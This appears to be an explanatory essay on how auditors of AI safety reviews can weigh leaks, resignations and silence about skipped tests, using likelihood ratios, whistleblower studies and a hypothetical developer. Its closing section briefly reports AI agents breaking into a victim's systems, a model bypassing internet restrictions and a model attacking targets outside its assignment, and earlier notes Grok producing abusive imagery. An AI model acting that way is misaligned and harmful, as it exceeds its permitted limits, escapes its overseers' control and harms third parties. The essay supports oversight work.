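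This pressure claim is well confirmed. The remark about failing at the process could mean that the team broke a rule, or only that it was ashamed of how it had worked. The party doesn't settle which, because many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and a company can plan a party before it knows the result if it is still willing to cancel. An auditor looking for a bypass would need to compare the tests the framework required with the ones the team completed, and check whether the advisory group had the results before the launch.

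### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. AIWI's summary says the report drew on eight sources familiar with the testing, including a tester of the o3 model. They said that testers had six months to test an earlier model and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers who have only a few days will probably miss an ability that takes two months to find, even if staff follow every rule.

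They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. This could be a skip claim, depending, as with Heron 4's extra week of training, on how much the model changed after testing and what the rules required. OpenAI adopted its 2025 framework in the same month the article appeared, so much of the testing that the sources described must have happened under the previous framework.

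An auditor could settle the complaint with a list of the versions OpenAI tested, a list of the versions it released, and a record of how much training separated them. The complaint would be minor if the versions were nearly identical, but the earlier test scores might not apply at all to a model that had since learned to use new tools.

AIWI says METR corroborated the report, but doesn't specify which points. An outside tester such as METR knows how much time it had with a model, but may not know which version OpenAI's own staff tested. AIWI's summary also omits OpenAI's account. The claim about time looks solid, given the number of sources and OpenAI's earlier admission about GPT-4o. The claim about versions rests on the same eight people, and AIWI doesn't say how many of them made it.

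### Warnings at xAI

In February 2026 the Washington Post reported on how xAI came to let its Grok models produce sexual images. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X gave the paper internal documents and said that safety staff had "repeatedly warned management" that the tools could be used to make child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI's summary, the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025, and Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people in pictures.

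The accusation that safety staff objected and management carried on is close to a claim that management overruled a safety review. But AIWI's summary cites no rule that required the staff's approval, and it's unclear whether they were formally reviewing a release or telling their bosses what they feared. If xAI gave them no power to stop a launch, management broke no procedure by ignoring them, however bad the decision was.

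The summary includes no reply from xAI. Earlier reporting by Business Insider offers some support. In September 2025 it spoke to more than 30 current and former xAI workers, who said that users had asked Grok for sexual material involving children and that Grok had sometimes produced it. AIWI adds that xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, while other companies sent 67,000 related to AI. Failing to report illegal content after release would be serious, but it wouldn't show that xAI had skipped a review before release.

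The safety team's size could matter more to an auditor than the warnings. She could list every safety check that xAI's rules required in 2025 and ask how three people completed them all.

### A review that approved the wrong thing

At Meta, the problem was the reviewers themselves. The company's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved an internal document of some 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. Reuters obtained the document in August 2025. According to AIWI, it allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information as long as they added a disclaimer.

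The source was one anonymous employee, but the report did not depend on that person's word alone, because Reuters had the document and Meta confirmed that it was real. Meta revised the document, attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

These rules could take effect without anyone skipping a review. An auditor who checked only for missing signatures would have found none and passed the document. To object, she would have had to read it and disagree with the people who signed it. The leak is among the best-documented disclosures from inside an AI developer, but it contains no evidence that anyone bypassed a review.

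### How many of AIWI's cases allege a skipped step

The 16 anonymous AI safety cases in AIWI's collection come from a larger set of 30, and most of the 16 reached the public through the press.

AIWI calls the 30 cases "selected" without explaining how it chose them. It works from published stories, so it can't include complaints that reporters turned down or couldn't confirm. It also uses "AI safety" broadly. The 16 include a dispute over data centre financing and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, a case in which several of the people who spoke gave their names.

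Sorted by what the insiders alleged in AIWI's summaries, the 16 look like this.

| Main allegation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a model without the required approval | 1 |
| OpenAI shortened its testing and tested earlier versions | 1 |
| xAI's management ignored safety warnings | 1 |
| Meta's reviewers approved harmful chatbot rules | 1 |
| Other failures in products or reporting, with no safety review named | 3 |
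| Government contracts and government use of AI | 3 |
| Business, research, staffing, critics and leaks | 6 |

Only one entry, on Hagey's reporting, clearly claims that a review was skipped. It concerns the 2022 India test, which Kokotajlo had already described under his own name and Microsoft had confirmed. The claim that OpenAI tested earlier versions would count as a second if the rules required testing the final version. A generous reader might also include the employee who changed Grok's instructions to spread a conspiracy theory, since xAI presumably required someone to approve such changes, but AIWI's summary mentions no approval step.

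The figure of one or two out of 16 depends on what insiders told reporters, what reporters could publish and what AIWI then selected, so it isn't an estimate of how often developers skip reviews. It does show that "anonymous AI safety disclosures" is a poor search term for an auditor looking for missing tests.

AIWI is also generous about what the disclosures achieved. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post's story. But it also says the Business Insider story from the previous September triggered a criminal investigation in France, so the police already had reason to act before the Post's story.

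### The risk to anonymous sources

The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to help find leakers. The tool had access to the company's internal Slack messages, email and documents. According to AIWI, staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with those records to identify who had access to the leaked information. The report rests on a single anonymous source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on OpenAI to be more open about the practice, and legal scholars asked whether it complied with California labour law.

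A company has legitimate reasons to look for leaks, since an employee could be selling its designs to a competitor. But the same search can lead to someone who told a reporter about a skipped test. Because it shows only who could have known about the test, colleagues who said nothing may also come under suspicion.

The details that make a claim easy to check also make its source easier to identify. Suppose an article says that Larkfield rushed Heron 4. Perhaps 400 employees have written messages about the schedule, so searching those messages would tell the company almost nothing about the source. If the article says that nobody ran the cyber tests before 14 May, perhaps only six people ever discussed it, and Larkfield can interview them all in a morning. A source who knows the date and the test therefore has a strong motive to keep both out of print, which may be one reason why many anonymous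 accounts describe pressure but few name a missing step.

A reporter can protect her by waiting until more people know, or by finding the same fact in a document that hundreds of staff can open. It is harder to protect her when asking Larkfield for comment, because a precise question reveals what has leaked before the story appears. Kokotajlo had already resigned and was willing to be named, so he could let Roose ask Microsoft about the India test.

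## How far a report, a resignation or silence should move an auditor

Suppose Larkfield's auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone skipped part of Heron 4's safety review. Then a researcher resigns in protest, or a tester reports a missing test, or nobody says anything. Each should change her estimate, but by very different amounts. The Larkfield figures in this section are invented, because no developer has published the records needed for real ones.

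### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, one skipped review for every nine complete ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if someone skipped a step than if nobody did. Suppose a researcher resigns and attacks the company's culture after 12% of releases with a skipped step and after 8% of releases with a complete review. The ratio is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5, so a resignation like this raises the odds of a skipped step from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, and the chance from 10% to about 14%. The change is small because people also resign in protest from companies that follow their own rules.

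A tester's first-hand report that nobody ran the cyber tests before 14 May is much stronger evidence. If staff send such a report after 40% of skipped reviews and 5% of complete ones, a ratio of 8, it raises the chance that a step was skipped from 10% to about 47%. The report is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right because complete reviews are far more common. Out of 1,000 releases, the 100 with a skipped step produce 40 reports, and the other 900 produce 45 mistaken ones. The people who send those 45 may be honest, since another team may have run the tests without telling them.

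If the auditor then finds an independent record that supports the tester, with a further ratio of 10, the chance rises to about 90%.

| What the auditor learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance of a skipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A general protest | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| A specific first-hand report | 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| The same report and an independent record | 8 × 10 | 80 to 9 | 90% |
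| Silence, where staff report 40% of skipped steps | 0.63 | 0.63 to 9 | 7% |
| Silence, where staff report 10% of skipped steps | 0.95 | 0.95 to 9 | 9.5% |

The starting estimate matters a lot. If the auditor had started at 1%, the report would have raised her estimate only to about 7%, and the report and the record together would have raised it to 45%. The ratios are also matters of judgement. A company's substantiation rate can't replace them, because it measures how many reports investigators confirmed, not how often a complete review prompts a mistaken report. One auditor might give the tester's report a ratio of 5 and another 12, which would put the chance at 36% or 57%, but both would still open the job log.

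### Counting each source once

Suppose two newspapers report that Larkfield skipped the cyber tests. If the auditor multiplies the odds by 8 for each story, she gets an 88% chance that the tests were skipped. But if both reporters spoke to the same tester, the second story would probably have appeared whether or not the tester was right. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the chance stays near 47%. The second story would deserve more weight if its reporter had also found new evidence, such as an email cancelling the tests.

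An auditor can make the same mistake with records. The tester may have noticed the problem because she saw a gap in the job log. If the auditor opens that log and sees the gap, she learns that the tester read it correctly and didn't make it up, but not whether another team ran the tests on a different system. Bills for computing time would be a better check, because they would show a run that the log had missed. Microsoft's records were useful in this way when they confirmed the GPT-4 test in India, since they didn't depend on what Kokotajlo had heard.

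*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), a theoretical paper, finds that judging someone on several accusations combined can distort witnesses' incentives and make their reports less informative. An auditor with five vague complaints about five releases should therefore check each release against its own records before concluding from the number of complaints that they are right.

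### What silence is worth

Silence also has a likelihood ratio. If staff report 40% of skipped steps, 60% go unreported. An honest process draws no report 95% of the time, so the ratio is 60/95, or 0.63. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the chance that a step was skipped from 10% to about 7%. If fear keeps 90% of skipped steps unreported, the ratio is 0.95 and the chance falls only to about 9.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a year without reports.

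The silence of several people may be no stronger evidence than the silence of one. If six people knew that safety tests had been cancelled, and each had an independent 60% chance of keeping quiet, all six would do so only about 5% of the time. But if all six work for the manager who cancelled the tests, whatever keeps one of them quiet probably keeps the others quiet too.

Fear can also make the reports that arrive weaker evidence. If it stops honest reporters but not people with a grudge, staff might report 10% of skipped steps while still sending mistaken or malicious reports about 5% of complete reviews. The ratio for a report would then drop from 8 to 2, and the chance that a step was skipped, given a report, would drop from 47% to 18%. If fear deterred both groups equally, there would be fewer reports, but each would be as strong evidence as before.

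### Why an auditor should sometimes check without a complaint

How much people fear retaliation depends partly on what the auditor does with their reports. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014; final version published as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, 2019) analyses this with a mathematical model. It focuses on cases where so few people know about the misconduct that anonymity doesn't protect whoever reports it, such as when one of two police officers on patrol breaks the rules.

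At Larkfield, the wrongdoer could be a manager who wants to skip the cyber tests, and the witness could be the only tester who knows. The tester decides whether to tell the auditor, and the auditor decides whether to investigate. The manager can't see what she told the auditor, but he can see an investigation, and he can punish her afterwards.

If the auditor investigates only after complaints, the manager can tell from any investigation that the tester complained. He can threaten to ruin her career if the auditor ever turns up. A severe enough threat keeps her quiet, and he loses nothing by making it because he never has to carry it out. The auditor receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

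Random checks weaken a manager's threat to punish testers who complain. Suppose Larkfield has 40 releases in a year, and the auditor checks the two that drew complaints and four others chosen at random. Only two of the six checks follow a complaint, so a tester can plausibly deny that she made one. The threat is also harder to keep credible, because the manager must sometimes punish a tester who said nothing, which gives testers less reason to keep quiet.

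What matters in the model is how much more often the auditor investigates with a complaint than without one:

investigation ratio = chance of a check after a complaint ÷ chance of a check without one

In the example, this ratio is 100% divided by about 10.5%, or 9.5. It is a likelihood ratio because it measures how strongly an investigation suggests that there was a complaint. If it is too high, the manager can easily silence the tester. With the illustrative payoffs behind one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's charts, this happens when the ratio exceeds about 9.7. The best policy under those payoffs is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5% of the cases without one.

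Ignoring half of the complaints makes sense in the model because investigating honest people is burdensome. Investigating a smaller share of complaints lets the authority investigate a smaller share of everyone else while keeping the same ratio between the two. Reading a job log takes little effort, though, so Larkfield's auditor could follow up every complaint and check about a tenth of the other releases. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that an authority may prefer to act on every complaint so that nobody suspects it of protecting wrongdoers.

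A single complaint rate provably can't show how much misconduct there is, because any rate is compatible with any amount, from none to universal. An absence of complaints could mean that managers are honest or that testers are afraid to report them, and many complaints could come from people with grudges.

A change in the complaint rate can be informative if the auditor increases checks on complaints and checks on other releases in the same proportion. Suppose a regulator that oversees thousands of releases doubles both, from 50% to 100% of complaints and from 5% to 10% of other releases. The investigation ratio is still 10, so in the model a witness's willingness to speak changes only if the manager's conduct does. If complaints then fall from 12% of releases to 8%, misconduct must have fallen by at least four percentage points. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise first making it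 safe enough for people to complain, then increasing both kinds of check together. Larkfield's 40 releases would be too few for this, because the number of complaints can change by a handful through chance alone.

Until 2004, Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined listed companies' accounts, investigated only after a credible complaint. It then began to examine 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. One explanation is that an investigation no longer implied a complaint, so a company's own auditor could complain without revealing that she had. But Europe was also changing its accounting standards at the time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case merely an anecdote.

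### What happens when reporting becomes safer

Legal protection reduces fear more directly, but it can also attract false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a University of Hamburg laboratory with 648 people, nearly all students, using six versions of a game.

Each round had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed the bystander. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth but cost the prosecutor money. The employer could then dismiss the employee, and had a financial reason to do so if the employee was less productive. In the main comparison, 120 people played without protection from dismissal, and another 120 played a version in which the employer couldn't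 dismiss an employee who had filed a report, true or false.

| Result | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
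| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that escaped detection | 29% | 38% |

Protecting employees increased true reports, but it increased false ones by a larger proportion. A report was about 3.7 times as likely after misconduct as when there was none if employees had no protection, but only about 1.5 times as likely if they had it. Silence became slightly more reassuring. Without protection, employers broke the rule about 40% of the time overall and 20% of the time when nobody reported them. With protection, they broke it just under half the time overall and 19% of the time when nobody reported them.

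These false reports were unusually tempting, since a less productive employee could save her job by making one and risked nothing. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer of them in real workplaces, where a false accusation can damage someone's prospects. In another version of the game, employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. False reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among the others, and 76% of all reports were true. Even so, prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, compared with 93% when there was no protection. They may have been too suspicious of people who stood to gain from reporting. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that this version isn't a good model for a law, because real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to prove them right.

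The payoffs also help to explain why prosecutors ignored so many reports in the main comparison. A prosecutor gained from investigating only if the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds. The share of true reports was above that level without protection and below it with protection. The stakes are very different for an auditor of safety reviews. If reading a job log takes her a day, and finding a skipped test is worth 50 days of her time, she should read it whenever the chance of finding one is above 2%. If the chance is 10%, she should read it even if nobody has complained. A report matters more when she is considering a more disruptive step, such as asking Larkfield to withdraw Heron 4 or interviewing everyone who worked on it.

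Plausible deniability can also increase reporting without any change in the law. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a manager who saw a complaint couldn't tell whether the worker had made it. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. The researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

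Before each release, Larkfield could ask all its testers whether a required test is missing, and record a fifth of the answers as yes at random. With 20 testers, about four would be recorded as yes even if nothing was wrong, so the total would be a poor estimate of how many had seen a problem. But the yes answers would give the auditor a reason to open the logs, and nobody could tell from her visit who had really said yes.

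### Following up a claim that someone skipped a step

When the tester reports that nobody ran the cyber tests on Heron 4, the auditor has to protect her first, because every later step could expose her. If the auditor asks only for the Heron 4 log, the manager can guess why. The auditor should instead ask for the logs of several releases at once, preferably as part of a routine people already expect. The auditor should also secure copies before anyone hears the allegation, from a backup if possible, so that nobody can fill in missing entries afterwards.

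Next she needs the version of the safety framework that applied on 14 May, to see whether it covered this model and whether it required this test or only recommended it. She can also learn from it what records a complete review should have left, such as a job log entry, a score and a chapter in the Capabilities Report. A missing record isn't quite proof that the test wasn't run, so she should look for traces elsewhere, including the bills for computing time.

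A second witness is most useful if he saw something firsthand. The auditor should interview him separately and ask an open question, such as how the cyber tests went, without repeating what the tester said. He may decline to answer, but that shouldn't count against the tester. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's National Health Service, gives a colleague's refusal to back up a report a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, provided that the person judging the report knows it was a refusal. Someone summarizing the case may write only that no other witness supported her, which makes a refusal look like a contradiction.

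The auditor should then ask whether anyone authorised an exception. A valid exception would name the test, come from someone with the power to waive it, and predate the release.

The auditor should write down what she concluded on each point and what she couldn't settle, and tell the tester as much of the result as she can. If the records show that another team ran the tests on 9 May, the tester made a reasonable mistake. She should have the same protection as if she had been right, and her colleagues will notice how Larkfield treats her.

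### What audit standards require about tips

Financial auditors already have rules for handling tips. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards more than 130 jurisdictions use, has rewritten its standard on fraud. The new version, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

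Under this standard, an allegation of fraud, from inside or outside the company, counts as suspected fraud as soon as the auditor learns of it. Even if it is unproven, she has to find out enough to judge how it affects the audit, question the appropriate managers and, where appropriate, the board, and assess whether any investigation or remedy by the company is adequate. She can stop after these steps only if the matter is clearly inconsequential.

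The auditor must also understand the company's whistleblower programme, if it has one, and how managers and directors deal with the allegations it receives. This requirement is new, according to the board's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). The standard suggests, but doesn't require, inspecting the programme's files for tips that nobody is investigating. The auditor must ask directors whether they know of any tips or complaints about fraud. Managers must confirm in writing that they have disclosed any allegations they know of that affect the accounts, including those from former employees.

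The standard doesn't oblige an accountant to investigate a skipped cyber test. It covers fraud that could make a company's financial statements materially wrong, and Heron 4's missing test probably wouldn't do that. A developer could still ask whoever audits its safety reviews to follow the same rules. The written confirmation would be especially useful because Larkfield's executives would have to state that they had disclosed every allegation of a skipped review, and an executive who hid one would be making a false statement to the auditor.

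### What to ask people who leave

An exit interview is a chance to replace silence with an answer. Most of the people who know about a skipped step may never volunteer it, but some will say so if someone asks directly. The interviewer should work for the board or an outside reviewer, not for the managers who approve releases, and should ask every departing member of the safety and testing teams the same questions:

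- Which releases did you work on, and which parts of their reviews did you carry out or see for yourself?
- Do you know or suspect that anyone skipped or changed a required step? Which model, which step and which week?
- Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you?
- Which record would show it, and who else would know?
- Did anyone approve an exception?
- Did you report it at the time? To whom, when, and what happened next?
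- Has anyone discouraged you from raising it, or has any agreement left you unsure what you may say?

A vague question about why someone is leaving will mostly produce vague complaints. With a specific question, a "no" is also evidence. Suppose 70% of leavers who knew about a skipped step would admit it when asked, and 2% of the others would mistakenly claim that there was one. A "no" would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 98, or about 0.31, and would lower the chance that a step was skipped from 10% to about 3%, compared with 7% for ordinary silence. This applies only to someone who was in a position to know, which is why the first question matters.

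People may still hold back while they wait for a reference or a final payment, so the interviewer could call again three months later with the same list. Larkfield should also put in writing that the answers won't affect anyone's pay or shares, and that no agreement prevents a leaver from going to a regulator.

### How failures came to light in 2026

Several of the AI failures that became public in 2026 surfaced without a tip from an employee. The victim of July's attack by OpenAI's agents disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to those agents, and OpenAI's own monitoring alerted staff to the model that had bypassed its internet restrictions. A government evaluator reported that, in a simulation, a model had attacked targets outside its assignment. At xAI, though, former employees made the story public by talking to the press.

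These cases are mostly failures of containment, in which a model got past a limit on what it could do, rather than skipped reviews. They are a few well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of failures each route uncovers. Break-ins have victims and escapes leave traffic in a log, so both are easier to discover without an insider than a skipped test. But an auditor can work backwards from an incident by asking which required test should have revealed the danger and whether anyone ran it before the model went into use.
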